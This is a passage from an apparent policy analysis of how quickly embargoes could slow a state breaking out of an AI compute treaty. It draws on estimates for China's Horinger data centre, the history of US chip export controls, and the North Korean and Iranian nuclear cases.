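*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the best study of a single Chinese site, a campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and looked for cooling equipment, since AI servers draw more than ten times as much power for their size as ordinary ones and so need more cooling. They excluded one zone with few cooling towers, which left four buildings. They estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Other signs, such as moving fans and parked cars, suggested that three of the four were running by August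 2026.

Satellite images do not show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's directory entry on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, shows that the calculation also relies on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the racks in the area.

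According to Cottier and Bye, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch's other figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would make it 5 per cent. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger has less than 3 per cent of the 3.3 million H100-equivalents that China may hold.

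Horinger alone would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, so China could train a typical strong model of 2026 without joining sites. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take six months.

Chinese sites are growing, though perhaps by less than their chip counts suggest. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch's projection for Horinger implies that each 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, which would make the new site about as powerful as Horinger is today. The new site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to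 The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

### Owners, chip types and power

Scattered ownership is probably the easiest obstacle for a government to overcome. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers already train on chips that someone else owns. For example, it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. A government in a breakout could similarly order companies to hand over their clusters, and the chips could stay where they are.

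An order like that is less useful for chips held in small lots. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time. Other deals were far larger, but some of China's smuggled chips are probably in server rooms that would add little to a frontier run even if the state controlled all of them.

Mixing chip types can waste capacity because faster chips have to wait for slower ones. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every chip does a share of each step and then waits for the slowest to finish. If half the chips in a cluster are H100s and half are 910Cs, and all get the same amount of work, the H100s run at 76 per cent of their speed and the cluster loses about 14 per cent of its total capacity. Giving the slower chips less work avoids most of that loss, but it requires software that runs well on both types.

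Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, but to manage with domestic ones, at extra cost, when they have to. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test that claim. Smuggled Nvidia chips have better software, but Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers could.

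Some chips suit only part of a training run. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the export controls of the time. Together they amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of China's legal imports by computing power. Their large memory makes them better at running models than at training them. A violator could still use them in reinforcement learning to generate the many attempts a model must make at each kind of task, and save its faster chips for updating the model.

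Weaker chips also need more networking, because the same work takes more of them. Huawei now joins 15,488 chips in one cluster with optical links, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A run on all of Horinger would have to coordinate about seven times as many chips. Huawei's clusters suggest that China has at least some of the necessary networking technology domestically, so an embargo on networking equipment might not delay the run.

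Power matters mainly if the state wants to move its chips. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, about twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia chips. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in one place would need more than 2 gigawatts. The chips already have power at their current sites, so networking those sites would usually be quicker than building a giant new site.

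### Training one model at several sites

When a model is trained at several sites, each site processes part of the training data, and the sites then combine their changes to the model's parameters. The amount of data they must exchange is a bigger difficulty than distance, which adds little delay because a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about a hundredth of a second.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each. One full exchange is 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. If each training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange after every step, the chips spend 44 per cent of their time waiting. If the sites exchange after every hundred steps, the waiting falls below 1 per cent. The drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more steps to reach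 the same quality. (The numbers are illustrative, and engineers can shrink the exchanges or overlap them with other work.)

There is little published evidence from China. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, describes a network that connects computing centres in 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That would be remarkable for a frontier training run, but a promotional figure is weaker evidence than an actual run of that size. ChinaTalk, by contrast, argues that network delay probably rules out large-scale training on chips rented abroad. One of its readers disagreed, and the arithmetic above supports the reader, at least on delay.

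Joining a few large sites seems well within reach for a capable state. Horinger and the two sites of similar size would together provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If linking them caused no loss of efficiency, they would finish 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, instead of the six that one site would need. If linking them reduced their speed by a quarter, it would take two and a half months.

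Joining the whole national stock is much less plausible. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would require at least twelve sites as large as Horinger, and Cottier and Bye found three. The rest would have to come from many smaller sites, each with its own mix of chips and network connections. For a single run in China in late 2026, 80,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents is more realistic than the millions in the national totals. The remaining chips could still help a violator by taking over ordinary services while the big sites trained.

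### How long it takes to assemble a cluster

A state that has chips but no suitable data centre needs much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project typically takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The first phase of Stargate Abilene took 13 months. Their ten countries do not include China, but Epoch's record of Horinger, in China, shows similar times. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation.

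Much of that time is spent on construction. For a building at Horinger that seemed structurally complete in September 2026, Epoch assumes that installing the servers will take only three more months. Expanding a working site can also be fast, as when Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in less than six months. A violator with an empty building and a power connection might therefore need a few months, while one starting from bare ground would probably need more than a year.

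Finke recommends that a state be required to give four months' notice before it leaves an agreement, based on the fastest data centre build so far, which took four months, rather than the twelve months planned for a gigawatt site. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement has been far behind but acquires enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The members need to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. With a notice period of a year, the outsider could finish building after four months and train for another eight while the members were still bound by the limit.

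Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. Finke assumes the members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. Finke also assumes that build times stay the same, though they could fall if a smaller data centre became enough for a run at the limit.

The argument depends on the outsider still having to build a cluster. A state with one already running can start the forbidden run on the day it decides to. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month, three months before a member that gave notice on the same day could lawfully start one. It would also be past the stage where construction depends on deliveries from abroad. Three of the buildings at Horinger had passed that stage by August 2026.

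## How fast past chip controls reduced a target's computing power

Four years of American controls on China give some idea of how long the denial lag can be. The lag starts when a government decides to cut supply. The rule then comes into force and shipments stop. After that, the target runs down its inventories, its chip stock stops growing, and its models end up weaker than they would have been. After a US decision, the legal steps usually took between a day and a month, but China's chip stock has kept growing throughout the four years.

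The controls are an imperfect guide to a treaty embargo because the United States never tried to deny China every AI chip. It left weaker chips on sale, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some stronger chips with case-by-case review. A total embargo would probably have a larger effect, but it would work through the same steps.

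### From the decision to the last legal shipment

A rule can take effect on the day the government announces it. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export A100 and H100 chips to China, effective immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, phased in broader ones that October, applying its limits on chip-making equipment on 7 October and those on advanced chips on 21 October.

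The next major rule, in October 2023, was due to take effect more slowly. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that it would apply 30 days after publication. Fortune (2023) cites a newspaper report that the company was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. But six days later, on 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the controls already applied to its main data-centre chips (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023).

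Reports differ on when the most recent rule, which covers chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, takes effect. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it takes effect immediately, on 16 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), a weaker source, reports a 90-day delay. A delay that long would matter because 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

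Legal shipments can stop as soon as a rule takes effect. The clearest case is the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter, but could not ship another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended 18 days later (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the following three months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*.

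These figures allow a rough estimate of the denial lag. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours strict controls, equated a $16 billion order with about 1.3 million H20s, or $12,300 each. At that price, the $10.5 billion of lost sales comes to about 850,000 chips. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so China lost around 130,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 per cent of what it held at the end of 2025. The ban took three and a half months to make China's stock a few per cent smaller than it would have been. The effect on working data centres must have come later, since a chip due to ship in July would not have been running that month.

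Governments have spent much longer on the decision itself. Plans to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, leaked nearly six months before the United States adopted them in December 2024, according to IFP. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, took longer. The Commerce Department began investigating it for possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the new rule on data centres abroad followed only in November 2026. (Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.)

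Diplomatic concerns may explain part of that delay. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late, and that Donald Trump suggested his Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A treaty violation would be much more serious than smuggling, which should speed up a decision, but it would also give the governments involved more to lose from a confrontation.

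Smuggling continues after legal sales stop. In October 2026, a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s, a successor to the H100, despite being on a US export blacklist, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Illegal deliveries have not ended four years after the first controls, so nobody knows how long it would take to stop them.

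### Buying ahead of a ban

Buyers who expect a ban stock up, which delays its effect. Huawei used the six months between the leak and the memory controls to buy a year's supply of memory, according to IFP. It also violated the controls by using shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits, from TSMC. IFP estimated that these stockpiles, which a ban on finished chips would not have affected, might be enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips. At Cottier and Bye's rate of 0.76 of an H100 each, a million of these chips would supply 760,000 H100-equivalents, nearly ten times what Huawei's Horinger campus holds.

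In November 2026, Chinese companies reacted within days to the threat of new curbs. On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged an affair, reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. By Thursday, AsiaOne reports, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity in data centres outside China, fearing that the scandal would lead Washington to restrict it. One major cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity, and smaller laboratories were considering approaches to suppliers in Southeast Asia. Traders inside China had started to stockpile restricted chips before the new rule came on Monday 16 November.

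In a breakout, the hoarded chips matter more than the rented ones, because a host country can cut off access to those, but no later rule can take back chips already inside China.

A state planning a breakout would be better placed than these companies because it would not have to guess the date. It could spread its purchases over years and present them as ordinary growth. It would also care less about price. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At that price, 100,000 H200s would cost about $11 billion. Many governments could afford that, although such a large purchase on a grey market would drive the price up further and be hard to hide.

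American controls are only one reason for those high prices. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing does not want to depend more on American technology and has not approved large imports to the mainland. Beijing has allowed several big internet companies about 10,000 each.

This stockpile shows that an embargo might do little at the start of a breakout. As IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains, the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the chips in Hong Kong come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what China held at the end of 2025. They are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing could approve their import in a day. It would still have to install them, and at one kilowatt per chip they would need about 600 megawatts, more than three times what Horinger uses. The chips might therefore take months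 to become useful, but an American embargo would not add to that delay unless the installation needed foreign parts.

### How long the held chips stay useful

An embargo would not stop a state's chip stock from growing if the state made its own chips. China made about half of its stock at home. IFP cites a forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would raise its output of dies for Huawei about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. IFP estimates Chinese production at only 1 to 2 per cent of US output in 2026, but a breakout requires only enough chips for one run.

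Even if the stock stopped growing, its chips would stay useful for years. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have been trained on it. It defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training FLOP when it came out. For the five chip designs starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. IFP also uses a figure of about four years, and notes that as of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still consisted mainly of H100-generation chips.

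A chip would do as many calculations on the last day of a three-month run as on the first, even though it would lose about 6 per cent of its value if that value fell evenly over 3.9 years. Epoch's 3.9-year figure measures how long a chip stays competitive, and developers retire chips mostly because better ones arrive. IFP expects lifespans to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year. A state under embargo would have no newer chips to switch to, so it would keep the old ones.

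Chips break, but slowly. In 2024, Meta published a detailed record of failures during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. The run is small and old by current standards, but its failure rate is still informative. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and traced about 250 of them to the chips and their memory. If each of those 250 faults had destroyed a chip and Meta had replaced none, the cluster would have lost 1.5 per cent of its chips. If each of the 419 interruptions had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been 2.6 per cent.

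At Meta's failure rate, a violator would lose about 2.5 per cent of its chips in a three-month run and about 10 per cent in a year of continuous use. Both figures are probably too high, because many faults need only a restart or a repair. Chinese chips may fail more often, though IFP attributes the unreliability of Huawei's chips to their software. Even at three times Meta's rate, a violator would lose less than 8 per cent of its chips in three months, and it could replace them with chips from less important sites. A ban on spare parts would therefore have little effect on the first run, but over several years it could remove a substantial share of the stock.

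### Whether the controls made Chinese models weaker

Nearly everyone agrees that the controls left Chinese companies with fewer chips. People still disagree about how the shortage affected those companies' models, partly because the two sides measure different things.

Supporters of the controls cite estimates of how much computing power new chips will provide. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese laboratories, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. IFP calculates that, without American exports or smuggling, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited sales of H200s would cut that advantage to less than seven times.

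Chinese executives have also described the shortage as a constraint. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that two days after the November 2026 rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced computing power and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. His remark about training time was a forecast, made too early to show an actual delay.

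Sceptics cite the capable models that Chinese companies have produced under the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but argues that laboratories have adapted with more efficient algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model for far less money than its American rivals. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) adds that a blockade leaves the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers. It cites GLM-5, a capable model that the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely with domestic chips.

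The Brookings argument rests partly on a claim that AI scaling had "hit a wall" by February 2026. That claim was soon outdated. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, and developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The point about GLM-5 does not depend on whether progress had slowed. If domestic chips were enough to build a strong model, an embargo on foreign chips could not have prevented it.

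The DeepSeek case supports both sides less clearly than they suggest. According to IFP, the company trained its V3 and R1 models mostly on H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls and sold legally. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States banned it in October 2023. DeepSeek released the two models in December 2024 and January 2025, more than a year after the ban. Supporters of the controls see this as the result of leaving a gap open. It is also the best real example of a held stock outlasting a cut in supply, because DeepSeek was still using chips from that short buying window to train leading models long after the ban.

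The size of the controls' effect on Chinese models remains uncertain, because nobody can observe how far behind American models they would have been without the controls. In May 2026, three and a half years after the first broad controls, Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic believes the gap would be wider if Chinese laboratories had not smuggled chips, rented them abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Training on another model's outputs would help less in a breakout, since a state trying to build something stronger than any existing model has no better model to copy.

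The evidence is mixed on whether denial speeds up domestic substitutes. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls. IFP argues that China's factories cannot meet demand, so American chips add to the supply without displacing Chinese ones. The chips waiting in Hong Kong partly support both arguments, because Beijing is protecting its domestic industry even when American chips are for sale.

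Tencent's experience suggests that companies turn to domestic chips when they lose access to foreign ones. Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports that the company is adding computing power through Chinese suppliers. Lau said these suppliers could fully support its inference, and Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports his prediction that an embargo would slow AI until domestic supply caught up. If he is right, substitution would weaken an embargo in its later years, when it should otherwise matter most.

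### Which steps a treaty could shorten

A treaty could save the most time on the decision. Its members could agree in advance which goods to ban and what would trigger the ban, much as the 2015 nuclear deal did for UN sanctions on Iran. They could also write the national rules beforehand, so that a notice to exporters would be enough to stop shipments. This last part is realistic, since the United States has several times imposed a licence requirement with immediate effect.

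| Step | US controls on China | Sanctions agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Six months to two years or more | Days, if members agree that a violation took place |
| Rule in force | Same day to 30 days, or possibly 90 | Same day |
| End of legal shipments | Same day for the H20 | Same day |
| End of smuggling | Not reached after four years | Shorter if members track every new chip |
| Use of inventories | About a year's supply of memory at Huawei | Unchanged unless the treaty limits stockpiles |
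| Chip stock stops growing | Not observed | Depends on domestic production |
| Weaker models | At least several months behind after three and a half years, for several reasons | Little change for the first run |

The condition in the first row could delay sanctions. An accused state would deny the violation or call it a misunderstanding, and members that traded heavily with it might want more evidence. If sanctions needed unanimous agreement, one reluctant member could restore most of the delay the treaty was supposed to remove. A rule that imposed sanctions unless a majority objected would be faster, but governments may hesitate to sign up to an embargo they cannot veto.

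If sanctions are agreed in advance, a potential violator also knows exactly what to stockpile. The treaty would therefore need to limit inventories in normal times. It could, for example, allow deliveries only to monitored data centres that were ready to install the chips, and cap the number of spares. Members would have to count memory and dies as well as finished chips, or a state could stockpile those components, as Huawei did. IFP proposes that chips report which country they are in, which would make diverted shipments easier to notice.

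With all of this in place, other states might stop legal shipments within a week of detecting a violation. In an open breakout on 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then have about three weeks left. Inventory limits would prevent the violator from adding a large reserve of chips but would not stop the run.

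## Nuclear cases in which a violator already held the material

No state has yet broken an AI agreement, but two countries have broken or abandoned nuclear commitments while holding material that could go into bombs. North Korea had plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and Iran had enriched uranium. Other states cut off supplies to both, so these cases show what an embargo can do once the violator has the main ingredient.

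### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea received fuel oil and other benefits for freezing its reactors and the plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. According to NTI, an American arms-control group, it also agreed to store the fuel already removed from its one working reactor safely, and eventually to dispose of it without separating the plutonium inside the country. The disposal never happened, and the fuel stayed in a pond at Yongbyon, under IAEA seals, for eight years.

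The deal collapsed in late 2002, after US officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. In November the consortium that supplied the oil stopped shipments at Washington's urging, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA (2002) that it would restart its facilities, and on 21 December it cut most of the seals on the reactor. It then removed the seals on the pond, which by the IAEA's count held about 8,000 irradiated fuel rods. The IAEA announced that the last inspectors were due to leave on 31 December. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

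The Congressional Research Service describes these steps as a response to the oil cut. North Korea may have wanted a pretext, but the oil was one of the things it stood to lose by breaking the freeze, and after November the oil was already gone. In this case, denial came before the breakout and probably helped trigger it.

The oil supplied heat and electricity, so stopping it did not affect the rods. North Korea later said it had finished separating the plutonium from the rods by mid-2003. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited in January 2004 and found the rods gone from the pond. He estimated that they had contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five bombs at 5 or 6 kilograms each.

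The Independent reported at the time that the CIA believed the working reactor could produce enough plutonium for one bomb a year. The rods therefore held about as much plutonium as the reactor could produce in five years, and North Korea could use them within months. The reactor ran on uranium that North Korea mined domestically.

North Korea had also begun building two much larger reactors, which by one US estimate could have made enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year. It never finished either, in large part because of the eight-year freeze on construction. But the freeze left in place the small stock of plutonium North Korea already had, which was enough for a first test.

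| Date | State of the programme | What denial could affect | What it could not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Rods under seal, reactor shut down | Heat, electricity and the benefits of keeping the deal | The rods |
| January 2003 | Inspectors gone, treaty withdrawal announced | Any imports needed for the unfinished reactors | The rods and the separation plant |
| Mid-2003 | Plutonium separated, by North Korea's account | Imports for missiles and later weapons | Plutonium for about five bombs |
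| October 2006 | First nuclear test, with broad UN sanctions five days later | Finance, arms trade and growth of the arsenal | The remaining plutonium and what the test had taught |

This was a weak trial of denial, because broad UN sanctions came only after the test and China kept trading with North Korea throughout. A harsher embargo might have persuaded the government to stop, though it could not have removed the plutonium. Other states had nearly four years between the inspectors' departure and the test to attempt this, whereas a frontier training run would leave them only a few months.

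Restoring the freeze would also have been harder than keeping it. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* warned in 2003 that it might be impossible to recreate the situation of late 2002. Once the inspectors had left, nobody outside North Korea could confirm what it was doing with the fuel, and any new deal would have started from an uncertain estimate of its plutonium.

### How the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time

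The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reduced Iran's stock of enriched uranium at the outset. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia that December. It also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and was allowed to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. The deal capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The US government estimated that these limits lengthened breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

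A rough calculation gives similar figures. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). If centrifuges turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is:

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, in the product, waste and feed. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges does a little under 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,500.

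| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work remaining | Time on 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,500 SWU | 4 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 43 kg | 85 SWU | 1 week |

(The figures assume waste at 0.3, 0.7 and 5 per cent respectively, and no time lost in rearranging the centrifuges.)

The 203 kilograms of low-enriched uranium that the deal permitted Iran was only a quarter of the amount needed for a bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, so breakout would have taken about a year. Before the deal, Iran had more than enough low-enriched uranium and about twice as many centrifuges running, so the same calculation gives a breakout time of about two months.

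The deal therefore worked by removing things Iran already had. With a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, even the small plant that the deal allowed could have produced enough for a bomb in about a week (bottom row of the table).

### The stock grows back

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring under the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service. By March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week.

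The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 as 9,874.9 kilograms, nearly fifty times the cap in the 2015 nuclear deal. That included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs at 43 kilograms each. American sanctions were in force throughout this growth. They cut Iran's income but did not stop the enrichment, which Iran was doing itself.

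The closest nuclear parallel to an embargo during an AI breakout comes from November 2024, when Iran had begun preparing to stop adding to its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington group that tracks Iran's programme, pointed out that such a cap would not change breakout time. Iran already had several times the uranium needed for one bomb, so producing more would not help it finish the first one sooner.

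Returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year either. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that Iran had learned too much from running better centrifuges.

### Snapback

The 2015 deal also contained snapback, the best-known example of sanctions agreed in advance. Any participant could notify the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

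France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The six restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They also ban other countries from selling Iran enrichment equipment.

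The automatic part of snapback took 30 days, as designed, but European governments triggered it more than six years after the first verified breach. They had hoped to save the deal, and acted only seven weeks before their right to use snapback expired. An AI treaty with the same mechanism could stop a reluctant member from blocking sanctions, but some government would still have to decide to start the process. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 H100-equivalents takes 29 days, so it would finish before an embargo imposed after 30 days could affect it.

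Iran said in response that it would suspend an arrangement to restart inspections, which it had reached with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier. It formally ended the arrangement on 20 November. As in North Korea, inspectors lost access after other states cut supplies, although in Iran they had been shut out of the bombed sites since June.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By September Iran needed to replace centrifuges, so the sanctions' ban on equipment could slow its recovery. The ban could have more effect because the bombing had destroyed some of the equipment Iran already held.

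### The position in late 2026

The bombing delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies estimated Iran needed three to six months to build a complete weapon before the June 2025 strikes, and nine months to a year afterwards. The estimate had not changed after two months of a second war, which began in February 2026, partly because American forces had mostly hit conventional targets. Iran also still had uranium, and Slattery and colleagues concluded that setting the programme back much further might require removing or destroying it.

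Nobody outside Iran can now say exactly where that uranium is. The IAEA believes it is still in the country, but by June 2026 could no longer give its quantity, composition or location. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November the United States and three European governments complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched part for a year and a half. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material.

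Negotiations have centred on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Under a June 2026 memorandum, Iran would at least dilute it, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the country "will not remove a single atom" of the uranium, as quoted in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Ten days later, the foreign minister was open to a deal if the uranium stayed in Iran, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026).

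Iran now faces UN sanctions, American sanctions and a US naval blockade of its ports. Few countries have been under heavier economic pressure. The IAEA's board also reported Iran to the Security Council in September, but Russia and China will probably veto further action there, according to Al-Monitor (2026). American and Iranian officials both say that enrichment has not resumed, so Iran seems to have stopped adding to its enriched uranium, though probably more because of bombing than sanctions. In *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), the physicist James Acton still gives even odds of an Iranian weapon within three years.

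UN sanctions imposed between 2006 and 2010 helped bring Iran into negotiations, and under the 2015 deal it gave up most of its uranium, partly to have the sanctions lifted. This is the best evidence that denial can reduce a stock, by making the owner want to trade it away. But the deal came more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, and Iran installed most of its centrifuges in that time.

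### Where chips differ from uranium

In both countries, cutting off supplies limited what the government could add to its programme but did not remove what it already had. Breakout time grew substantially only when Iran gave up uranium and centrifuges. The same should be true of chips, since it depends only on the violator already having enough of them. Other parts of the comparison are less certain.

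Inspectors can weigh uranium, and before the 2025 attacks the IAEA had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. By contrast, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate for the chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) nevertheless argues that, with substantial preparation, checks built into chips would mostly face problems that nuclear arms control has already solved, while algorithms and data would be harder to track. That preparation would have to come before a breakout, because the IAEA could no longer verify Iran's uranium once its inspectors lost access.

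Each bomb uses up uranium, so cutting off the supply eventually limits the size of an arsenal. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent could supply about ten bombs, and an eleventh would need material from another source. Chips are reusable, so an embargo on them limits how fast a state can train models but sets no fixed limit on how many it can train.

The amount of uranium in a bomb also hardly changes. A 300-kilogram cap on uranium meant nearly the same thing in 2025 as in 2015, even though better centrifuges could enrich it faster. A cap on chips would loosen every year as algorithms improved, unless the parties kept lowering it.

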